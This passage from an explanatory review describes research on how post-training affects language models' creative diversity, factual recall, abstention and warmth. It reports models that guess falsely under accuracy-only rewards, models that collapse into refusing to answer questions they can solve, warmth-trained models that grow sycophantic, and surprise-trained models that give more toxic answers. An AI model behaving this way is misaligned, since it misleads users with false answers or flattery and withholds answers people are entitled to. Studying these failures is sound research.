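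The researchers measured how a story moves between topics by calculating the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. Stories that linger on one subject and then jump to another score higher than stories that advance in even steps. A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence, and a separate set of embeddings captured style. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*.

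| Measure | Human ending | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

The base model imitated human writers poorly. Its endings were too emotional, and its style varied six times as much as theirs. Post-training corrected both problems but then went too far. Topic changes became more even after SFT (0.089) and again after DPO (0.081), while RL had no further effect. Variation among the five endings each model wrote for the same opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO.

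The final model also wrote similar endings for very different kinds of story. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the three sources in the human endings, but by only 3.3 points in the final model's. *The New Yorker* stories lost the most because they were furthest from the model's usual style.

Post-training lowered this combined share in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models too, but the overshoot was smaller. On *The New Yorker* stories, Qwen2.5-32B's share fell from 67.6% to 38.9%, close to the human level of about 41%, whereas OLMo's finished at about 20%. The comparison between base and SFT models is also uncertain, because the base model received only the story, while the later models received the story and instructions. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the endings felt flat.

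Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) measured how predictable stories become over the stages of training in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. They took two model families with 7 billion weights, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the model from every stage write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then ran each story through the other family's base model and averaged the −log(probability) it assigned to each token, the same quantity that SFT minimizes. A lower average means a more predictable story.

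OLMo-2's base stories averaged 1.915. The average was 9.2% below that after SFT, 7.0% below after DPO and 7.7% below at the final stage. Zephyr's average started at 2.105 and was 24.9% lower after SFT and 24.0% lower after DPO. By this measure, nearly all the change came from SFT. But when the researchers scored the stories with each family's own final model, relative to its base model, the stories also became more predictable at DPO. DPO may therefore strengthen a model family's own habits more than it makes the writing predictable in general.

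These studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety the most. The results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO can remove only the variety left after SFT, and how much is left depends on the data.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

When Karouzos and colleagues tested story writing, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. Sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, and sixteen from the final model to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the final model's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Models trained with RL alone kept almost all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of their comparisons.

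Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combined quality and diversity in one number. For two stories with quality scores V₁ and V₂, each between 0 and 1, their measure is

V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity)

Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2. Their score is 0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.072. If a preference-tuned model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6, their score is 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.256. The tuned model scores more than three times as high, although its stories differ from one another only half as much.

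The researchers found this pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models on 100 story prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging both quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models were 4.58 standard deviations less diverse than base models when the measure left out quality scores, but 1.53 standard deviations more diverse when it included them. Including the scores also moved the preference-tuned models from below SFT models in diversity to above them.

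Computer programs allowed a stricter test of the explanation, because a program either runs or fails. Among the programs that ran, those from preference-tuned models duplicated one another more often than those from SFT models. But the preference-tuned models still produced more distinct working programs overall, because many more of their programs ran.

The appropriate measure depends on the use. Someone who asks for thirty story ideas and discards the bad ones may get more usable ideas from the tuned model. A magazine that receives a thousand stories written with the same model has more reason to care about how similar the good ones are.

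Surprise is an even less reliable guide to originality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable without making them worse. Asking for an improbable story had no clear effect. Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more common, made the stories less predictable, but one of them contradicted itself by describing a river on a map and then calling it missing. The two researchers read four pairs of stories blind and judged the ordinary story better and more creative in every pair.

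AI judges can fail at this task too. When the researchers asked Zephyr's SFT model which of two texts was more creative, it chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time. When they asked which was better, it chose the intact story 88% of the time.

### Creative Preference Optimization

If the problem lies in which answers training favours, one remedy is to give original answers more influence. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Creative Preference Optimization*, using answers people wrote for psychological tests of creativity, with tasks such as thinking of new uses for a rope, inventing metaphors and finishing a sentence. At least two people had rated each answer.

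The researchers paired higher-rated and lower-rated answers to the same prompt, which gave 42,058 pairs in English. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT on 5,275 highly rated answers, then applied a modified form of DPO to the pairs, using LoRA. The new loss is

(λ₁ · diversity + λ₂ · novelty + λ₃ · surprise + λ₄ · quality) × DPO loss

The scores in brackets describe the preferred answer, and the constants λ set how much each score counts. Diversity is the answer's average distance in meaning from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty compares how much the words in the answer vary in meaning with how much they vary across those other answers. Surprise is how improbable the answer is according to Gemma 2 27B, and quality is a reward model's score. All four are rescaled from 0 to 1.

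The formula changes how much each pair counts but never reverses a human preference. With each λ set to 1 and quality left out, a preferred answer that scores 0.9 for diversity, 0.8 for novelty and 0.7 for surprise gives its pair a weight of 2.4. A conventional preferred answer that scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 gives its pair a weight of 0.6, a quarter as much.

On new prompts, each version of the model generally did best on the property it was trained for, with little loss of quality. This result is partly circular because the researchers used the same formulas for training and testing. Their models also gave more distinct answers on NoveltyBench, an outside test that counts how many of ten answers differ in ways a user would care about. However, the model trained only with SFT scored higher on quality in that test.

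Ordinary DPO on the same pairs produced more creative answers than GPT-4o and the other commercial models tested, so DPO doesn't have to make writing conventional. Its effect depends largely on whether the people choosing the preferred answers were looking for creativity.

Fifteen human raters made 320 comparisons, and the version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise beat every baseline, including GPT-4o and the original Llama. Agreement between raters was moderate (0.463, where 1 is perfect). But the test used only four prompts, all of them sentences to complete, and the researchers used their own automatic score to select each model's best answers, so the result doesn't show that the models write better stories.

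When asked to complete "At a sleepover we", the original Llama wrote about turning a basement into a mystical "Dreamscape", while the version trained for surprise wrote about guests operating on one another to implant an adrenaline gland. The researchers also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers after the training, even to prompts that didn't invite them. This may be partly because the training data included tests of "malevolent creativity", such as coming up with ways to take revenge.

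### CreativeInstruct

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, tried to recover some of a base model's variety without its poor control. They had the base model and its post-trained version write together, one token at a time. The base model supplied the next token when it was uncertain, and the post-trained model supplied punctuation and the more predictable tokens.

The researchers collected 12,000 such texts from 4,000 writing prompts and placed markers around the passages from the base model. They then used SFT with LoRA to train the post-trained model on the marked texts. The resulting model inserts the markers itself as it writes, so it needs no second model.

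They tested five models on story writing. GPT-5 mini estimated how much the plots differed, based on the number of changes needed to turn one story's sequence of events into another's. It also rated coherence and relevance out of 5. A reward model rated writing quality out of 10. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Model | Plot difference | Coherence | Relevance | Writing quality |
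|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 → 0.545 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 → 0.523 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 → 0.483 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 → 0.478 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Plots became more varied in every model, but only slightly in Qwen3 32B. Coherence and relevance fell in all five models, although the paper claims that there was no loss of quality. The stories may have become more interesting partly because they strayed from the prompt.

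Training on the same texts without the markers raised Llama's plot difference to 0.523, so the markers account for little of that model's gain in variety. They seem to matter more for quality, because in all five models the version trained with markers scored higher on writing quality than the version trained without them.

Sahu and colleagues also tested a Llama model trained with Creative Preference Optimization. It scored 0.514 for plot difference and 6.09 for writing quality, below CreativeInstruct on both. Its training data was mostly short answers to creativity tests, so comparing the models on stories puts it at a disadvantage.

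For the human evaluation, three students compared sets of five short stories from the original and retrained Llama on 50 prompts. They judged the retrained model's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons, which was statistically significant, and more diverse in 57.4%, which was not. Their agreement on quality was worse than chance, so the researchers left those ratings out. The human evaluation therefore supports the claim that retraining made one model more creative, but not the claim that it preserved quality.

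### Accuracy after training for originality

Neither study checked factual accuracy after training. NoveltyBench includes factual prompts, such as a request for an African capital, but Ismayilzada and colleagues measured the variety of the answers and their reward-model scores, not whether they were correct.

Sahu and colleagues tested the retrained Qwen3 8B and the original model on AMC, a set of competition mathematics questions. After the same RL training, the retrained model solved 47.8% of the problems and the original solved 43.8%. More varied attempts may have helped the retrained model find better solutions during RL. But RL can reward correct solutions in mathematics, and nothing comparable corrects a false date in a story or an essay. Testing factual recall before and after training would show whether originality and reliability share enough internal mechanisms that changing one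 disturbs the other.

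## Training a model to be more accurate

Fine-tuning a model on true statements can make it give false answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that this happens mainly when the statements are new to the model.

Training can make a model more accurate in three ways. It can add facts that the weights did not hold, improve recall of answers that the model already held but seldom gave, or teach the model to abstain where it would probably be wrong. SFT on new facts is a risky way to add knowledge, while RL can improve recall a great deal. Rewarding abstention reduces guessing but usually also reduces the number of correct answers.

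### How new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already recall. They gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples. If the correct answer never appeared, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

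The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did little harm early in training, when it had learned few of them, and more harm later. Test accuracy, in per cent, closely followed a linear formula (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model had learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. When every training example was unknown, the model scored 37.5% if training stopped at the best moment and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On questions it had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% at the end. Trainers can avoid most of this damage by stopping early or by removing unknown facts from the data.

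In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They kept only facts that a model got right in all of 20 trials or in none. They trained on 8,000 of each kind and held back other known facts for testing. The facts were isolated, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book, so learning one gave the model no reason to change its answer about another.

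In the first pass or two through the data, the smallest Qwen model learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-back questions correctly. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the loss came from learning the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

### Why similar names interfere

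The loss has several possible causes. The model might be learning to answer even when it hasn't stored the relevant fact. It might be running out of room to store facts. Or new facts might interfere with stored facts about similar things.

To compare these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on facts it already knew by 39 percentage points, while facts about places with random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points, even with a million of them. If the model had learned to answer whether or not it knew the answer, or had run out of capacity,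 the random identifiers should have done similar harm.

The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens in a name-like place name with random tokens. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

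| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simple model of memory accounts for this pattern. Suppose the network represents each place as a vector k and gives every possible country a score. One training step on a new fact changes the score of a country for an old place by

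η · A · (k_new · k_old)

η is the learning rate, A depends on the countries involved, and the last term measures how much the two places' vectors overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". A random identifier pushes just as hard, but its vector overlaps less with Milan's. By this account, the facts most at risk are those whose correct answer had only a small lead to begin with and whose subjects resemble many of the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues use the account to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much each will cause.

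In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues invented biographies and taught some of them to Qwen2.5-1.5B to serve as known facts. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about people's universities, subjects and dates. When all the training examples of one type, such as universities, involved new facts, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Including some known examples of that type greatly reduced the drop.

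The fine-tuned model also gave less attention to the person's name when it began its answer. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of that attention and reduced the errors. Weaker attention to names may contribute to the damage, but it doesn't by itself explain why Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers did so little harm.

### Protecting known facts during fine-tuning

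Many people fine-tune a model to change its format or manner, without needing to teach it facts. For this use, Kaplan and colleagues tested training only some of the weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The table shows the smallest Qwen model's accuracy, in per cent, after training.

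| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the model's attention layers taught it to answer in the right format but taught it almost none of the new facts. It kept nearly all of the facts it had learned before.

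When the new facts are wanted, the researchers recommend self-distillation, which penalizes a model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. They train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy as the teacher. They then continue training on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

L = L_SFT + λτ² · average over tokens of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

L_SFT is the ordinary SFT loss. p₀ and p are the probabilities that the teacher and the model in training give to each possible next token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ, here 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities, so the comparison depends mostly on the most likely tokens. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the RL objective. It becomes large when the model in training gives a low probability to a token that the teacher gives a high probability,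 so penalizing it directly discourages forgetting.

Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on held-back facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary SFT (within 1.5 points). Methods that limit changes to the weights (LoRA, weight decay and two other penalties) left accuracy on the held-back facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Using LoRA, as most hobbyists do, is therefore not enough to protect a model's knowledge.

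The damage is smaller with ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on held-back facts fell 2.6 percentage points with standard SFT, but rose 3.1 points with self-distillation and 4.3 points with attention-only training. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, the preference rate rose from 38.8% to 50.5% with SFT, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training.

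Persona training may cause similar damage. The teacher in Maiya and colleagues' character training was much larger than the models that learned from it, so its answers probably contained facts those models lacked. That might explain part of Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA, though their experiments don't test this.

### Recalling facts the model already holds

Models often store facts they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it, two of which asked about it in reverse. For example, a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played its first gig but not the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk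 club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Larger models mainly stored more facts, so small open-weight models probably lack more of them. But small models can also improve somewhat without learning anything new.

RL can provide that improvement. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three open-weight models for correct short answers and told them not to reason first. The researchers removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training data, so memorizing answers could not explain any gain. The table shows percentage accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

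| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| SFT | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| DPO | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| RL | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

The gain held in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B went from 34.6% to 49.6%.

RL improved accuracy mostly by making correct answers that the models could already produce more likely. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions a model had got wrong, RL fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and only 6% to 13% of those with none. After training, the models did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the untrained models nearly matched the trained ones.

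The most useful training questions were the hardest. Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data. The model eventually answered some of them correctly during training, and RL reinforced those answers. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar pattern with SFT. Training only on facts that the model sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts it always got right.

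This method needs some correct answers to reinforce. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy and did not meaningfully improve.

### Training on a model's own claims

Unfamiliar facts also cause problems in longer answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training on reference texts with training on a model's own writing, using Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B. The tasks were to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

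In the most successful method, the model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and another model split these into single claims. A probe then estimated how likely each claim was to be true. The probe is a small classifier whose input is the model's activations as the model processes the claim, so the researchers treat its output as a measure of what the model "believes". They kept the claims with the highest estimates, joined them into a new text and used it for SFT. If they kept no claims, they used an apology for not knowing the answer instead.

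The researchers checked the trained models' claims against Wikipedia. They also kept the number of claims in the training texts about equal across methods, since shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors. These are the results for Mistral's biographies.

| Training texts | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference texts | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
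| Reference texts, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own claims, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own claims, chosen by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe let through more false claims than the check against Wikipedia did, but training on the claims it selected still gave better results. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding. A true claim unfamiliar to the model may do more harm in training than a familiar one that is slightly wrong.

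Much of the gain, however, came from the model saying less. Training on randomly chosen claims raised the supported share by 24 percentage points, about half of the full method's 47-point gain, and worked almost as well as training on the reference texts. Training with the probe cut unsupported claims from roughly 44 per biography to 2 or 3, but it also cut supported claims from roughly 19 to about 8, and the model wrote no biography at all for 29% of the people. The remaining claims may also be vaguer, because those that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia check accepted.

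How much brevity contributes varies by task. For Mistral's medical definitions, selecting claims at random produced only 6.5 points of a 34-point gain. Choosing claims with the probe gave the highest supported share for all three models on all three tasks, though it beat the Wikipedia check by only 0.1 points on Llama 2's plot summaries. Training on reference texts lowered the supported share for those summaries from 47.4% to 25.8%.

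Some RL rewards measure both whether a source supports the model's claims and how fully the model answers the question, which discourages the model from raising its score just by saying less.

### The hallucination tax

RL on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever the guess might be right. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) named the resulting drop in abstention in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on problems with missing or contradictory information, where the right response was "I don't know". On one such set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of problems before training and 8% after.

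Training for accuracy can also make a model give more false answers to factual questions. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026), the same reward raised Qwen2.5 7B's share of correct answers, the usual measure of accuracy, from 23.0% to 37.0% on Natural Questions. But abstentions fell from 32.5% to zero, and false answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

To reduce the tax, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded models for declining to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly changed.

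The trained Qwen model also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary RL. The researchers take this as evidence that the skill carries over from mathematics. But all of their answerable test questions were mathematical, so they could not tell whether the model had also begun to abstain on factual questions it could have answered.

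### When answering pays

A more direct remedy is to give abstention its own reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 65% when r is 0.3, 50% when r is 0, and 25% when r is −0.5. Some researchers instead fix the reward for abstaining at 0 and vary the penalty λ for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at λ/(1 + λ).

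In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of r on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives percentages.

| Model | r | Break-even | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | untrained | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| | −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
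| | −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| | 0 | 50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| | 0.3 | 65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | untrained | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| | −0.5 | 25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| | −0.25 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| | 0 | 50 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| | 0.3 | 65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

The break-even formula explains much of this table. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at r = −0.5 abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, constant abstention earns 0.3 per question. Without the extra option, Granite had answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, so answering everything would earn it about −0.06. Unless it could identify which answers were likely to be right, its best strategy was never to answer. Qwen had answered 67.5% correctly, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, slightly more than constant abstention.

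The model trained at r = 0.3 gave 17.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the untrained Qwen, but also 17.4 points fewer correct ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 71% to 82%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of them, so RL had almost no abstentions to reward. After training at r = −0.25, it solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then used SFT to teach abstention before RL, replacing a random 30% of the example answers with "I don't know". This model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. The researchers compare it with the untrained model, which made roughly twice as many errors. Compared with the model trained by RL alone, it got 31 percentage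 points fewer right and 8 points fewer wrong.

### Why a model can stop answering altogether

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can stop answering even questions it would usually get right, so Granite's collapse into constant abstention isn't necessarily a sensible response to its reward.

If a model answers with probability s, every training update to that probability contains the factor s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore changes very slowly, even if answering would now increase its reward. The KL penalty, which normally pulls a model back towards its starting behaviour, contains the same factor and so weakens too. The collapse into not answering can begin when answering everything loses reward on average. It spreads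 from hard questions to easy ones because whether the model answers either kind depends partly on the same internal signals. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion weights in one experiment stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of RL, can also make the penalty for wrong answers weaker than intended. It samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and earn 0, and one answers. That answer then scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the original penalty was. A penalty of 4.5, which should make the model answer only above 82% confidence, then works like a penalty of 1, with a break-even point of 50%.

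The outcome also depends on how fast the model improves. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems with numerical answers, starting from about 70% accuracy. With a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, the model passed that level within 40 steps and kept answering. With a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 90%, its accuracy on the problems it attempted reached only 77% to 80%, and it abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

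### Rewards that adapt to the question

A fixed r is the same for every question, but abstaining makes sense only on questions the model can't answer. KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, sets the reward separately for each question. The model writes several answers, and if at least one is correct, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge. Correct answers then earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

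Early in training, many groups of samples contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers, which would push the model towards always abstaining. To prevent this, KARL first uses the ordinary reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, on half of the questions. It then switches to the adaptive reward for all questions. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

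| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| RL: 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| RL: 1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

KARL gave 4 percentage points more correct answers than the untrained model and 38.6 points fewer wrong ones. The benefit carried over to biomedical questions, where wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and correct ones rose from 55.8% to 57.7%.

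Gao and colleagues describe this as reducing hallucination without sacrificing accuracy. That is true relative to the untrained model, but KARL's caution still led to 13.6 points fewer correct answers than the ordinary reward. Compared with the fixed reward for abstention, KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better unless a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

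When the researchers used only the ordinary reward in the first stage, the model completely stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention. Granite had the same problem with mathematics, because RL can't reinforce a response the model never produces.

KARL also sets a low bar for counting a question as within the model's knowledge. With eight samples, for instance, a question that the model gets right one time in ten has a 57% chance of counting. If it does, training penalizes the model for abstaining, even though it usually gets the question wrong.

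*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller adjustment. It keeps the fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but makes abstention more attractive on questions where most attempts fail and less attractive where most succeed. In a single training run, it beat the fixed rewards on 17 of 31 test sets.

### Separating the answer from the decision to give it

The model doesn't have to make the decision to abstain during training. Che and colleagues propose that it always answer and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for being correct and another of

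1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this second reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, a reported confidence of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while a reported confidence of 1 earns 0.70. Whoever deploys the model then chooses a threshold and hides the answers below it. A medical service could set it at 95% and a quiz app at 40%, using the same weights. In Che and colleagues' experiments, this training improved accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches the chance of being right) and let the model answer more questions.

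Stating the threshold in the prompt is less dependable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%. In other studies it reviews, how the prompt offered the option to abstain could matter more than the size of the penalty.

A separate model can also decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained such a selector for Qwen3-14B and compared it with a filter based on the model's calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the filter did, and a smaller share of them were wrong, but the study did not show that the selector works reliably on other datasets.

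## What training for warmth does to accuracy

Training a model to sound friendlier can make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that retraining five models to give warmer answers raised their error rate on factual questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was larger when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief. A later study found similar losses in accuracy from training that did not change the models' tone, so researchers still disagree about how much of the loss comes from warmth itself.

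### Making the models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues began with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They sorted the conversations into six types (factual, creative, technical, advice, refusals and other) and sampled equally from each, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They included refusals so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing.

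GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in the voice of a close and supportive friend. The researchers instructed it to show empathy, reassure the user, validate their feelings, and use informal language and the word "we". They also told it to keep all the facts and not make the reply much longer, and they compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that it had done so.

The four open-weight models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers trained them on the rewritten conversations using SFT with LoRA (rank 8, α = 16, learning rate 0.00001). They trained the fifth model, GPT-4o, through OpenAI's API, which adjusts all the weights. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the versions from the end of the second pass.

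### The tests and the scoring

The researchers tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation from a benchmark called MASK. They reworded the MedQA questions, which come from medical exams, so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models wrote free-text answers, and GPT-4o marked them against the correct and incorrect answers supplied with each test.

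GPT-4o was instructed to mark leniently, accepting an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, so a model couldn't lose the mark for a chatty opening. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. On a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 96% of the time.

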